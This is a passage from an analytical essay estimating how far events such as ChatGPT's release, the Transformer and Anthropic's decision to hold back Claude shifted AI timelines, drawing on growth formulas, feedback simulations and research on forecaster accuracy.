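Habryka reasoned that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products take off. That left $50–125 billion for ChatGPT and all similar products. Christiano pointed out that this limits the effect of any one product less than it seems to, because the variances of independent causes add up, rather than the sizes of their effects. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion. This makes it more plausible that one very successful product changed investment by $10 billion.

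Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of Habryka's total. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that its release shifted timelines by one to four weeks. He thought that drawing more people into the field was probably a more important effect of the launch.

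Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go directly towards general AI, so he expected it to count for three to five times as much as average AI investment. He also thought the extra investment would probably attract more, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made companies race far harder.

The formula shows how much each of these reasons contributes to the disagreement. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for an x of 2–5% implies an input that grows about threefold a year. At that growth rate, Habryka's multiplier raises x to between 6% and 25%, and the shift to between three and 11 weeks. The multiplier alone therefore accounts for much of the disagreement, though Habryka described the guess behind it as hugely uncertain. The racing scenarios could easily account for the rest. A 5% chance that ChatGPT brought general AI forward by two years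 adds five weeks to the expected shift, more than Christiano's whole estimate. The formula can't be used to determine whether that chance is 5% or 0.5%.

Christiano also said that the answer depends on how much of the growth is exogenous, meaning that it would happen whatever AI investors did. This determines which row of the table applies. Suppose AI progress depends only on AI investment, which grows by 25% a year. A world that had always invested 5% more would then be the same as ours, but 80 days ahead. But if chips and algorithms would keep improving anyway, compute grows faster than spending, and the field makes up for a missing 5% much sooner. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that takes 12 days. Two people who agree about the $10 billion can therefore differ almost sevenfold in their estimates of the shift, before accounting for racing.

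### How much time a technique saves

The same formula works for a new technique if we measure the technique by the compute it saves. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2. For a gain of m, the shift is ln(m)/g.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the gain from the Transformer using published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fitted a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size, training data and publication date. According to this formula, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The paper then added a separate advantage for Transformers over other designs, and estimated it as equivalent to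 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), which it described as nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

Other algorithmic improvements alone would have taken "nearly two years" to make up the difference. But compute was growing too. If it grew 4.5-fold a year, compute alone would have closed the 7.2-fold gap in 16 months, and compute and algorithms together would have closed it in only nine or ten. The 95% interval for the combined estimate runs from about six to 18 months. By the same calculation, DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to balance model size and data was worth three to seven months, since Ho and colleagues put its saving at twofold to fourfold.

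All these figures use a baseline in which nobody ever finds the technique or anything as good. If another team would have published the Transformer in 2019, models would have been less efficient for two years and then caught up. Milestones after 2019 would have arrived later only because of what was missing during those two years, such as the models people built with the technique and the money those models attracted.

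A single figure for the Transformer's gain can also mislead, because the gain grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* now puts the Transformer's gain over the older LSTM at 7.9-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. The gain extrapolates to about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 and 352-fold at those used in 2023. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate used in the paper, these four gains equal 1.5, 2.4, 3.1 and 4.2 years of compute growth. Any estimate of the shift in timelines therefore has to specify a milestone, because the Transformer brought later milestones forward by more.

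The largest figures are also the least certain. The LSTMs in these experiments had at most about 20 million adjustable values, and the paper acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. It is also unclear whether anyone would have paid for 352 times as much compute to train a worse design. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively, in which case some of the growth in compute is also due to the Transformer.

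Shifts from separate techniques cannot simply be added. When the MIT experimenters multiplied the gains they had measured for each improvement since the LSTM, they got 21.7-fold, but when they combined the improvements in one model, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding the separate shifts would give 2.2 years, instead of the 1.5 years implied by the combined gain.

### Simulations with feedback

The formula leaves out most of what happens between an investment and a better model. Money pays for the chips and researchers needed to produce better models, which earn more money and help with the next round of research. Several simulations are meant to represent these loops.

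Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, built an influential early model in 2023. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson started from an estimate of the training compute that general AI would need, based on comparisons with the human brain. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all. In the model, automating more tasks speeds up research, which raises effective compute and allows still more automation. The model predicted general AI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

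Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects this process to the whole economy. One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into automated work, and a third turns automated work into economic output, some of which goes back into AI. Investment also pays for research into chips and software. If S is the efficiency of software and R is spending on software research, then

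growth rate of S = θ × R^λ / S^φ

The constant θ sets the overall pace of software progress. If λ is below 1, doubling research spending less than doubles that pace, and if φ is above 0, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. An equation of the same form describes progress in chips, but developers benefit from better chips only if they buy them, whereas better software makes every existing chip more useful.

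The AI Futures Model extrapolates from what AI models can already do instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. It predicts when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding, then when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally how quickly AI will improve after that. At every stage, software progress depends on human labour, compute for experiments and help from AI. The first version estimated the date of the coding milestone mainly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In 2026 the AI Futures Project switched to a weighted combination of three methods, one of which tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. It also accounted for the fact that a developer has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes a very sudden takeoff less likely.

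### Changing one input

To estimate a shift with any of these models, an analyst can:

1. Run the model with the input as it actually was, such as the leading developer's compute in each year, and note the arrival date.
2. Work out what the input would have been under the baseline, for instance 2% less compute from 2023 onward.
3. Run the model again with that input and leave every other setting alone.
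4. Subtract the first arrival date from the second.
5. Repeat all this with many different settings, and report the range of differences.

Lifland's figure of two to three days for Anthropic's six-week training delay is a median from simulations of this general kind. The other settings must stay fixed between runs because they can affect the arrival date far more than the decision does. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Model and changed only how quickly AI gets better at judging whether an improvement will be useful outside the laboratory. That moved the projected automation of nearly all white-collar work from February 2029 to June 2027. An analyst who compared runs with different settings could easily mistake those 20 months for the effect of a decision.

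The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. AI capability F runs from 0, when AI can do machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It improves at the rate

dF/dt = p(F) × √(qK)

K is a company's compute, which doubles every six months, and q is the share it devotes to making AI more capable. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. p(F) represents help from AI and rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. Gan chose these numbers for illustration. F takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 if half of all compute goes to research, and 22.1 months if a quarter does. The table also covers a technique that provides the first tenth of the capability immediately, and a world in which p(F) never rises.

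| Change at the start | Time to F = 1 if AI helps more as it improves | Time to F = 1 if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 30.1 months |
| Half as much research compute | 22.1 months (4.1 later) | 35.2 months (5.1 later) |
| First tenth of the capability at once | 15.2 months (2.8 sooner) | 28.6 months (1.5 sooner) |

The simple formula predicts a six-month delay from halving research compute, because compute takes six months to double. The delay here is shorter because the cut affects only research done after it, not the capability that AI already has. For small changes, Gan's equation gives

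shift ≈ (ln(1 + x) / g) × (1 − e^(−gT/2))

where T is the time left until the milestone. With 18 months left, the shift is about 65% of what the simple formula gives. For distant milestones the two agree, and the square root makes no difference.

There is a similar gap between the simple formula and the estimate in a policy proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would limit research on more capable AI to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. In its example, a company starts at 64%. If the company's compute grows 2.8-fold a year, the formula gives a delay of 17 months, but the proposal's rough estimate is a year.

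In the two lower rows of the table, feedback from AI-assisted research makes extra compute less valuable, because the milestone arrives sooner and the compute has less time to build up an advantage, but it makes an early jump in capability more valuable, because better AI speeds up all later research. Even with feedback, a jump that initially puts the company six months ahead brings the final milestone forward by only 2.8 months. That is a pass-through of 46%, compared with 22% without feedback. The lead shrinks because compute keeps growing at its own pace, so the company reaches each later stage with less compute than it would otherwise have had.

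Delaying the use of new models in research is different, because it weakens the feedback itself. Gould and Bostock explain that their 60-day waits add up to no more than 126 days because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

Researchers disagree about how strong the feedback will become. Suppose AI does all the software research and the amount it can do rises in proportion to S. In *GATE*'s equation, the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−φ), so progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than φ. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think λ is probably greater than φ, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. They acknowledge that a shortage of compute for experiments and the months needed to train each model could slow progress, but they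 see plausible ways around both. The AI Futures Project was less confident in December 2025. It modeled a case in which AI got better only at choosing and interpreting experiments, with no extra compute or coding. With its median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before, and doublings sped up in only 38% of simulations.

The model has since turned out to underestimate how much AI already helps. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even their most aggressive forecaster's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speedup, the median date for an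 AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. Estimates of timeline shifts that used the old settings would also need redoing, because the strength of the feedback affects both the date and the value of a head start.

### If the boost fades or buys less than expected

The AI Futures Model uses a fixed projection of compute growth that doesn't respond to AI progress, which ronbodkin considers reasonable over about two years, barring a market crash. But the argument about ChatGPT is largely about whether investors responded to it. We can use a model with fixed investment to convert an extra 5% of investment into days of earlier arrival, but not to estimate how much investment the launch added, if any.

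*GATE* does let investment respond to results. It assumes that a single benevolent planner decides how much the world invests. In the standard version, this planner foresees everything, so a successful chatbot could not surprise it or frighten it into racing. In an optional version, investors are uncertain and learn from what AI can do. That is closer to what happened in 2023, but it still has no competing companies.

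The effect of extra money also depends on how much compute it buys. *GATE* notes that a $30,000 Nvidia H100 can do about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or 10^18 per dollar. If all of it went on chips at that price, $10 billion would buy capacity for 10^28 operations a year, far more than any training run had used by the end of 2025. In practice, some of the money has to go on data centres, power and staff, and the price of compute rises when the whole industry tries to expand quickly. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, much of the $10 billion will push up prices or take chips from other buyers.

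People and experiments can also run short. When the AI Futures Project added compute for experiments to a model that had counted only labour, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved about a year later. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added roughly another year. If skilled researchers are the main constraint, a launch that attracts students may matter more than one that attracts money for chips.

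The simple formula also assumes that the boost lasts forever. Suppose ChatGPT raised investment by 5% in 2023 but not afterward. That adds 5% of a year's research, or about 18 days of work at the 2023 pace. If the field is doing research eight times as fast by the time it approaches general AI, it could do the same work in just over two days. This is consistent with Christiano's guess that a one-year increase would bring general AI forward by less than a week.

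The true effect could be larger or smaller than that. Chips bought in 2023 kept working in 2024, and a company founded with the extra money may still be doing research a decade later. But some investors may have only committed in 2023 what they would have committed in 2024 anyway, in which case lower investment in later years offset part of the 2023 increase.

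## How reliable are the judgments of experts and insiders?

Some inputs to growth models can't be calculated and require judgment, such as how frightened Google's management would have been if ChatGPT had come out four months later. Usually an expert in the field or a person who worked at one of the companies makes that judgment.

### Asking forecasters before a launch

People nearly always make these judgments after the event, but OpenAI commissioned some beforehand at least once. While preparing to release GPT-4, it recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how different launch dates, publicity strategies and ways of selling the model would affect concrete indicators of what it called "acceleration risk". The term covered earlier AI timelines, as well as the spread of bad norms and competition between companies that lowers safety standards.

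The forecasters expected that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, partly because of acceleration risk. It released GPT-4 without the further delay in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model. It also said it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has limited effect, especially when people can try a new capability for themselves.

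OpenAI published the direction of these predictions but not their size, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters thought a six-month delay would hold the field back by three months or three days. OpenAI called the method experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. Neither it nor any other lab seems to have published any since. When Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, the estimate of two to three days came from an outside group, the AI Futures Project, after the announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's acceleration forecasts, founded that group after he left the company.

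### From a few days to seven years

Most estimates are far more casual. At the low end, Paul Christiano estimated that his own work on human feedback shifted timelines by a few days and that ChatGPT shifted them by one to four weeks. At the high end, a commenter in a 2023 online discussion about whether people were blaming OpenAI too much accused the company of "burning 3 to 7 years of the timeline".

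The commenter got this figure by "eyeballing" how much later someone else would have developed something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had neither scaled up GPT-2 into GPT-3 nor invested in human feedback. They thought that few organisations could have tried either, and that even fewer would have tried soon. They were not very confident in the number and asked for better-informed estimates.

The estimate of three to seven years is a guess about how much sooner chatbots arrived, but the commenter counted all of it as time lost before general AI. To justify that, the commenter described two extreme worlds. In one, only the price of compute determines when general AI arrives, so OpenAI's early language models didn't bring it any closer. In the other, only new ideas matter, so finding one early brings everything after it forward. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second. But if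 compute matters at all, probably only part of the shift in chatbots carries over to general AI, so three to seven years is too high for general AI even if it is right for chatbots.

The estimate is probably too high for chatbots as well. DeepMind's schedule implies a shift of about 13 months for models like GPT-3. DeepMind also already had a chatbot trained with human feedback, though a former OpenAI researcher had helped build it. Another participant thought Google and others had been only about six months from releasing their own products. The first commenter gave Google a 50% chance of releasing a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, though it was hurrying to answer ChatGPT.

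Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", but gave no number. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI.) Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that such AI would probably kill everyone, so the compliment was barbed, though Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI.

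Altman helped to found OpenAI, so he is a first-hand witness to Yudkowsky's role in its founding. But he only listed Yudkowsky's contributions. To estimate how much they shifted timelines, he would also have to say who else might have funded DeepMind, and when. If both labs owed their start to Yudkowsky, his effect could be much larger than any estimate for a single lab, because a baseline without him would have neither OpenAI nor DeepMind. The shift from GPT-3 is only about a year because DeepMind was close behind and would have taken OpenAI's place.

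It is also possible that he mainly changed which companies lead the field. In another online discussion, a commenter argued that AGI had been on course to come from the finance industry or from companies less interested in safety, and that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was a clear improvement.

### Almost right

All these estimates are hard to score because we never see what would have happened otherwise. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock called counterfactual history "the elusive control groups in policy debates" (Tetlock, 2015). He spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts and then asked them to explain what had gone wrong.

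In 1988, Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, experts who were at least 80% certain of their predictions were right only 45% of the time. Those who had been wrong often said that they had been almost right, since the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved Communism. Experts who had been right very rarely conceded that they had been almost wrong. Tetlock calls the "almost right" argument the close-call counterfactual defence. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) lists it alongside the off-on-timing defence, in which forecasters say that the event will still happen eventually.

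Political beliefs also shaped what experts thought about much older events. Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have become milder decades earlier if the Communist Party had removed Stalin around 1930. Liberals tended to think so, while conservatives, who blamed the Soviet system more than Stalin, tended not to.

People can fit the history of AI to what they already believe in the same way. In 2022, Google had a chatbot that it had not released to the general public. People who consider AI progress inevitable can call this a near miss, since Google could have launched first, while those who think OpenAI made the difference can point out that Google had the technology and still didn't launch it.

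Experts are slow to change their beliefs after a surprise. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock calculated how far they should have moved, given the odds they had stated beforehand. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the required distance, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved only 19%. If a surprise should have lowered someone's confidence from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. Many experts also later claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they had. Someone who now says that ChatGPT was bound to appear around 2022 may not have thought so in 2020.

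### Replaying history in games

Intelligence analysts often conclude after a failure that they would have avoided it by, for example, considering more hypotheses. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, noted in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that hardly anyone had measured how accurate such conclusions are. The FOCUS programme, for which IARPA invited proposals in 2017, used simulated histories because, unlike real ones, they can be run again with one decision changed.

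FOCUS had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, including Civilization V, a strategy game in which rival civilisations compete for territory and technology. The game is a reasonable stand-in for a race between companies because one player's move changes what the others do. IARPA says the programme helped analysts work out how history would have differed if somebody had acted differently on a given date. But its summary includes no accuracy figures, so it's hard to judge how much the methods helped or how good people are at this without them.

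A benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute does provide figures, but mostly for AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) introduced the first version in June 2026, built on Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. In a small pilot, the combined forecasts of ten people scored about as well as treating every range of answers as equally likely. These were ordinary forecasts of how a game would continue, and counterfactual questions would presumably be harder.

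The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI models in three simulations. In the Freeciv part, the researchers stopped eight games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times with different random events, which gave them close estimates of the true probabilities. Each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened next, and revised its forecast. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how far to move them. Their average squared error was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for a simple rule that used averages from other games and ignored the new fact, and no model beat the rule.

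The models did better in an epidemic simulation, where they predicted new infections after a quarter, half or nine tenths of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in that comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Here they were given the disease's parameters and the vaccine's effectiveness. Even so, without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from textbook epidemic equations.

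AI timelines are more like the strategy game, since nobody has a list of parameters for how Google reacts to OpenAI. If human experts resemble these models, we should trust their judgment of whether a launch sped up AI development more than their estimate of how much. That resemblance is doubtful, especially since the researchers mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings.

The models also overestimated rare events. In a city-building simulation, they gave average probabilities of 5 to 30% to events that happened about 1.5% of the time. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the researchers picked those questions for their low true probabilities. But a similar error would matter a great deal when estimating how much ChatGPT shifted timelines, because much of the expected shift may come from a small chance that its launch made companies race far harder.

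### What insiders know and what they want

An AI researcher quoted by Willison said that people at the leading labs usually know the state of the frontier months before anyone else. They also know their own company's deadlines and which products it had planned to release anyway. An analyst needs this information to estimate a local shift. But insiders know much less about their rivals' plans, and may be no better than outsiders at predicting how investors will react.

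Studies of political forecasting suggest that inside information can add little to accuracy. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that Tetlock's team of outside volunteers beat professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%. The analysts used a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. The volunteers' forecasts were combined differently, which may explain part of the margin. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that well-informed amateurs are "not appreciably less accurate" than specialists. Still, a company's unreleased models probably reveal more about its next launch than classified reports reveal about a foreign election.

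Insiders also have more reason to slant their accounts. A founder who is raising money wants investors to believe that the company changed the course of AI. When a regulator asks about the dangers, the same founder would rather say that rivals were about to do the same thing. Researchers, similarly, want credit for a discovery but not blame for its consequences.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as Geoffrey Irving's admission that GPT-3 gave DeepMind a push, deserve extra weight. Documents written before the decision are even better evidence, because hindsight can't have shaped them. For example, a launch calendar from the month before a rival's release can show what a company intended to do.

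### Asking better questions

A lab that wanted to repeat OpenAI's exercise could ask forecasters for two predictions before choosing a launch date. If it were deciding between March and September, they would predict when the closest rival would release a comparable model in each case. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of how much the lab's choice would shift the rival's release. The lab can score only the prediction for the date it chooses, but over many launches it would learn which forecasters to trust.

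The wording needs care, because predicting what will happen *if* a lab delays differs from predicting what will happen *because* it delays. Suppose the closest rival is equally likely to be nearly ready or far behind. A rival that is nearly ready has a 90% chance of launching within a year, and one that is far behind has a 30% chance, whatever the lab does. The lab can guess how its rival is doing, so it delays 80% of the time when the rival is far behind and only 20% of the time when it isn't. The chance that the rival launches within a year is then

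- 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42% if the lab delays
- 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 90% = 78% if it does not.

Delay seems to cut the chance of a rival launch by 36 percentage points, but in this example it has no effect. Lee and colleagues can separate the two questions in their simulations by changing the saved game themselves. For a real launch, the lab can tell forecasters to assume it will choose the date by drawing lots, so that the choice reveals nothing about its rivals.

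They also borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine, giving an AI model a question worded as if something had changed when nothing had. The model's accuracy barely changed. Human forecasters could get placebo questions too. If they predict that a meaningless change to a launch will speed up AI, they are probably reacting to the question itself.

General AI is too unlike a single launch to be a good subject for such questions. Forecasters can instead predict things they can check within a year or so, such as a rival's next release date, the spending plans companies announce each quarter, or the compute used in the largest training run. Someone still has to convert these predictions into an estimate of how much timelines shifted, and they can't check that conversion against any near-term indicator.

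It therefore helps to ask about each link separately, for example how much a launch hurried rivals, how much new money it attracted, and how much that money advances general AI. People who disagree can then see which link they disagree about. Splitting the question does not remove the uncertainty, though. If three numbers could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of about seven if the errors are independent, or 27 if they all run in the same direction.

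Detailed questions can also inflate probability estimates. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to think through many specific ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently. The experts then judged these alternatives more likely, and their probabilities for what happened and what might have happened added up to more than 100%. A forecaster who has just imagined six ways for a launch to start a race may likewise overestimate the chance of a race. To check for this, the lab could ask a separate group the plain question and compare the answers.

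*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that forecasters became more accurate when they received training in probability, worked in teams, and joined other top performers after doing well. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* starts from how often similar things have happened and then adjusts for the present case. For an AI launch, the starting point could be how long competitors took to match earlier launches.

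Forecasters should also state their answers as numbers. *A comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and had experienced analysts read the reports and estimate the probabilities their wording implied. The estimates were less accurate than the prices in a prediction market open to people across the intelligence services. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky would be even harder to convert into a number, since "more than anyone else" could mean a shift of a month or a decade.

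## Did Anthropic speed up its rivals?

Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year, promising to put safety first. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that three years later they were selling what was, by some measures, the most capable publicly available model. Critics accuse them of intensifying the race they had set out to make safer. Several of the founders had led the work on GPT-3 and the scaling laws at OpenAI. That work would have had much the same effect on timelines if they had stayed, so only what came afterward counts toward the effect of founding Anthropic.

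### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it released Claude only once publicly available models were nearly as good.

Amodei explained the decision more fully on a podcast in February 2026, as NDTV reported. He had feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he thought the race had started, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. He said Anthropic had probably lost its lead in consumer AI by waiting, but "probably the world gained a few months".

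He estimates a local shift, measured against a release in 2022. According to Perrigo, ChatGPT came out about three months after Amodei's decision. If Claude would have caused the same excitement immediately, holding it back delayed the chatbot boom by about three months. The delay was shorter if a company of roughly 50 people would have needed time to reach a large audience.

### Why ChatGPT came out in November

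According to a Reuters account published in June 2026 and carried by Daily Sabah, the unreleased Claude led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" that used the company's most advanced models, while John Schulman was separately working on a similar project, a chat interface. OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI, and Sam Altman told employees to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the new plan as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

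Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT early because it heard rumours that Claude existed. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its assistant on the same day as GPT-4, 14 March 2023, the rumours brought the first widely used chatbot forward by 104 days, or about three and a half months. If it would have launched at the end of March, the shift was four months.

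Four people familiar with the matter described the March plan to Reuters. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also reports that Altman pushed for the launch partly to beat competitors, although some employees doubted that the product was ready. In an earlier online discussion of Anthropic's release policy, one participant had estimated a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about a Claude demonstration.

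But Reuters did not name its sources, so outsiders can't tell how much each saw directly or whether they were repeating one another. They spoke three and a half years after the events, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and their rivalry was a popular subject. OpenAI had only considered a March launch. It might have postponed the assistant again, or hurried anyway when it heard about some other rival. The Atlantic mentions a second motive, to see how people would use the product, and OpenAI would have had that motive without Anthropic.

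The estimate can account for these doubts. Suppose there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would otherwise have waited until mid-March, and a 40% chance that something else would have led it to launch in mid-January. The expected local shift is then 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 2.7 months. These odds are invented, but the figure would fall below two months only if other pressures to launch early were quite strong.

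The two-week deadline also limits what Anthropic can have changed. OpenAI could not have trained a large language model in two weeks, so it must already have had the model and most of the interface. The rumours changed when the public could use technology that already existed.

### A few months gained or lost

Amodei thinks Anthropic lengthened AI timelines by a few months, while the Reuters account suggests it shortened them by a few months. Both estimates can be right because they use different baselines.

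| What Anthropic might have done instead | When the first widely used chatbot would have arrived | Local shift from what Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Release Claude at the end of August 2022 | About then | −3 months |
| Train Claude without any rumours getting out | Mid-March 2023 | +3.5 months |
| Never train Claude | Mid-March 2023 | +3.5 months |
| Never open | Unknown | Unknown |

On these dates, training Claude and releasing it immediately would have brought chatbots forward by six and a half months. Anthropic avoided about three months of that speedup by holding Claude back. Amodei deserves credit for avoiding those three months if the alternative was to release Claude, but not if the alternative was never to build it.

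The last row is unknown because the founders would have done something else. If they had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been no rumours about Claude, but OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers. According to one journalist, Amodei had argued there for making models bigger as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately. With his group still there, OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 sooner and released a chatbot later.

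### From an earlier chatbot to earlier advanced AI

A critic made the best-known estimate of Anthropic's effect in 2023, during an online discussion about whether a careful and successful AI company could reduce the risks from AI. The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months over the previous nine months, and that the effect would probably grow as AI helped to improve AI. The estimate rested mostly on the belief that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out early because of Anthropic. The critic thought nobody else was close enough to worry OpenAI, since Google had not been a serious competitor for months, and that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer, and then at the level of GPT-4 without adding features such as plugins.

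The Reuters account, published three years later, supports the critic's claim about ChatGPT but not the one about GPT-4. OpenAI was already considering a March release for GPT-4 before it heard the rumours, and it released the model that month. So the evidence for a local shift is limited to ChatGPT.

The plan's author replied that it was "a big leap" from a product arriving some months early to transformative AI arriving equally early. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Labs would have continued their research if ChatGPT had been released later. The companies that mattered most in those months were already in the field before the launch and had enough money to work at close to full speed.

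The reply also described two ways investors might have behaved. They might respond to how impressive the best public AI is, in which case the timing of ChatGPT hardly mattered, because GPT-4 would have impressed them just as much in March. Or they might need a certain amount of time to move money and people after a first shock, however large it is, in which case an earlier shock brings all the later investment forward. The author thought the truth was somewhere in between. ChatGPT also led politicians to pay attention to AI sooner, and if regulation eventually slows AI down, that offsets some of the speedup.

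The critic answered that three to five months was a lower bound, because early gains compound. But that is true only if the earlier start also made companies race harder than a later one would have.

With a pass-through of 10%, the 104 days become a final shift of about 10 days, and with 50%, 52 days. Paul Christiano estimated the total effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks. The rumours about Claude only hurried that release, so by his estimate they can't account for more than four weeks. By Oliver Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, the limit is 16 weeks.

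### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Amodei said on a podcast in 2023 that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration that happened late last year". He also thought AI companies shouldn't race ahead or build excitement about giant models, and that Anthropic needed models reasonably close to the best ones for its safety research. Many people concluded that Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier.

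Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in late October 2022, understood the policy to be that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and let other companies raise the standard first.

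In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude 3 Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise. Defenders answered that it had never made a public commitment, and one employee recalled only a general intention to think carefully about releases. Defenders also pointed out that Claude 3 was only slightly better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and did worse than a newer version of it.

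A leaked fundraising document from 2023 made the critics more suspicious. In it, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern saw no necessary contradiction, because a company could be too far ahead for newcomers to catch up even if it didn't release its best model. Others doubted that investors would give billions of dollars to a company that had promised always to sell the second-best product.

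Whether Amodei made a promise matters a great deal for how far people should trust him, but much less for timelines. A policy of waiting can slow a race only if rivals know about it and believe it. Amodei was describing such a policy privately in late October 2022, about two weeks before Altman ordered employees to hurry. OpenAI either had not heard of the policy or was unwilling to rely on it. A public commitment with penalties for breaking it might have given OpenAI a reason to keep to its March plan.

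The impression of restraint could also have affected timelines by helping Anthropic raise money and hire. An investor in its first funding round doubted that the impression helped much with fundraising, since the founders could easily have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists. The effect on hiring is harder to dismiss, because an engineer who joined Anthropic because it seemed unlikely to race, and who would have refused to work for any other AI company, adds to the number of people making AI more capable.

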